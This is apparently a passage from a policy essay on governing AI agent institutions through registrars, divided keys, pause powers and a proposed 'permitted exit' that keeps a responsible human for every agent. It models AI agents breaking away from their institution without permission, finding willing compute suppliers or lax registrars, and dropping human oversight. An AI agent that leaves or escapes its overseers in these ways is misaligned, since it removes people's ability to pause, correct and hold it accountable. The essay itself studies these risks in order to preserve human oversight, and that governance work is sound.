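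Blycha and her co-authors want the registrar to be independent of every AI operator and to owe duties to a court or regulator. They also want the public record to leave out names. But registries would still rely on a steward for the protocols' specification, testing and certification. The steward is currently Nooriam, which developed the protocols, though Blycha and her co-authors say a standards body could take over.

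Dividing the keys is a partial remedy. The DAO's curators needed five of eleven people to act, so no single one could block or approve a payment. But a group takes longer to respond to an emergency. One solution is to let any one keyholder pause an agent for a few days but require several keyholders, or a court, to cancel its registration or take its money. A bad pause would still do some damage, but it would expire. Dividing the keys doesn't help if the same government can pressure all the keyholders, a limit that He and colleagues concede.

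### One willing supplier

Competition also wears the barriers down. Suppose 100 companies sell computing power, and each has a 99% chance of refusing a breakaway group. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them refuse is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

The group therefore has a 63% chance of finding a seller, even though nearly every company would turn it away. Open weights increase the number of possible suppliers, since any company with suitable machines can offer the same model. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* notes that decentralised networks already sell access to models by contract. Registrars could also compete by asking fewer questions. He and his colleagues predict that the agent economy will fragment between jurisdictions with a strong rule of law and those without, so an agent refused in one might be accepted in another.

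This is a serious objection to relying on hardware alone, but a weaker one to relying on recognition, because one tolerant customer can't usually replace all the others. An agent in the earlier table goes bankrupt once more than a quarter of its customers refuse it, even if one customer never asks for registration. The same law also applies to the operator whichever supplier it uses, at least within the same country. As the number of suppliers grows, rules for agents will therefore have to rely more on customers and courts. But large customers can be persuaded or bought, and a fork with enough popular support could win them over, as some chain splits did.

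### A permitted exit with human oversight attached

If barriers cannot stop every departure, there is a case for offering agents a way to leave that keeps people responsible for them. None of the work on agent identity fully describes one, but the parts are available and could be combined in four steps.

1. The people responsible for a group of agents give notice that they want to leave. The institution counts these people and not their agents, so registering 24 copies adds nothing to an operator's vote.
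2. During the notice period, they receive copies of their agents' records and a share of the treasury that the rules set in advance.
3. The successor registers a responsible person for every agent. No agent gets wider powers than it had before, just as a delegated credential can only narrow.
4. The old credentials stop working when the new ones start, so that no agent can act for both institutions.

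Suppose the new rule is worth 8 points to each of the 60 agents in the earlier example. They each score 10 if they stay. If they each lose 3 points in records and customers by leaving without permission, they score 6 + 8 − 3 = 11, so the barriers would not stop them from leaving. If they lose only half a point through a permitted exit, they score 13.5, and they have good reason to take the route that keeps a human in charge. Their old institution also learns that its rule was unpopular, which it might not have discovered if they had left without permission.

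Permitting exit can lead agents to leave over small disagreements. If the new rule is worth only 5 points, agents would score 8 by leaving without permission, so they would stay. With a permitted exit they would score 10.5 and leave, and the 40 agents left behind would lose out. To prevent such splits, an institution can make exit harder, for example by requiring a longer notice period. It also has to guard against people who join only to collect a share of the treasury, as speculators did at Nouns DAO.

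Oversight could also become a formality. The responsible person may be in charge in name only, or may have too many agents to watch properly. Successors might choose the registrar with the fewest requirements. Registration alone can't solve this, so someone would have to check from time to time that the named person can pause the agents and has looked at what they do.

Finally, the agents or their operator may want to drop human oversight itself. A permitted exit would defeat its own purpose if it let leavers change that rule. The GPL is a model for this, because it stays attached to a program through every fork. Similarly, a successor institution for agents could be free to drop a spending cap or a bad tenet, but be allowed to deal with registered services only if it kept a person who can stop the institution.
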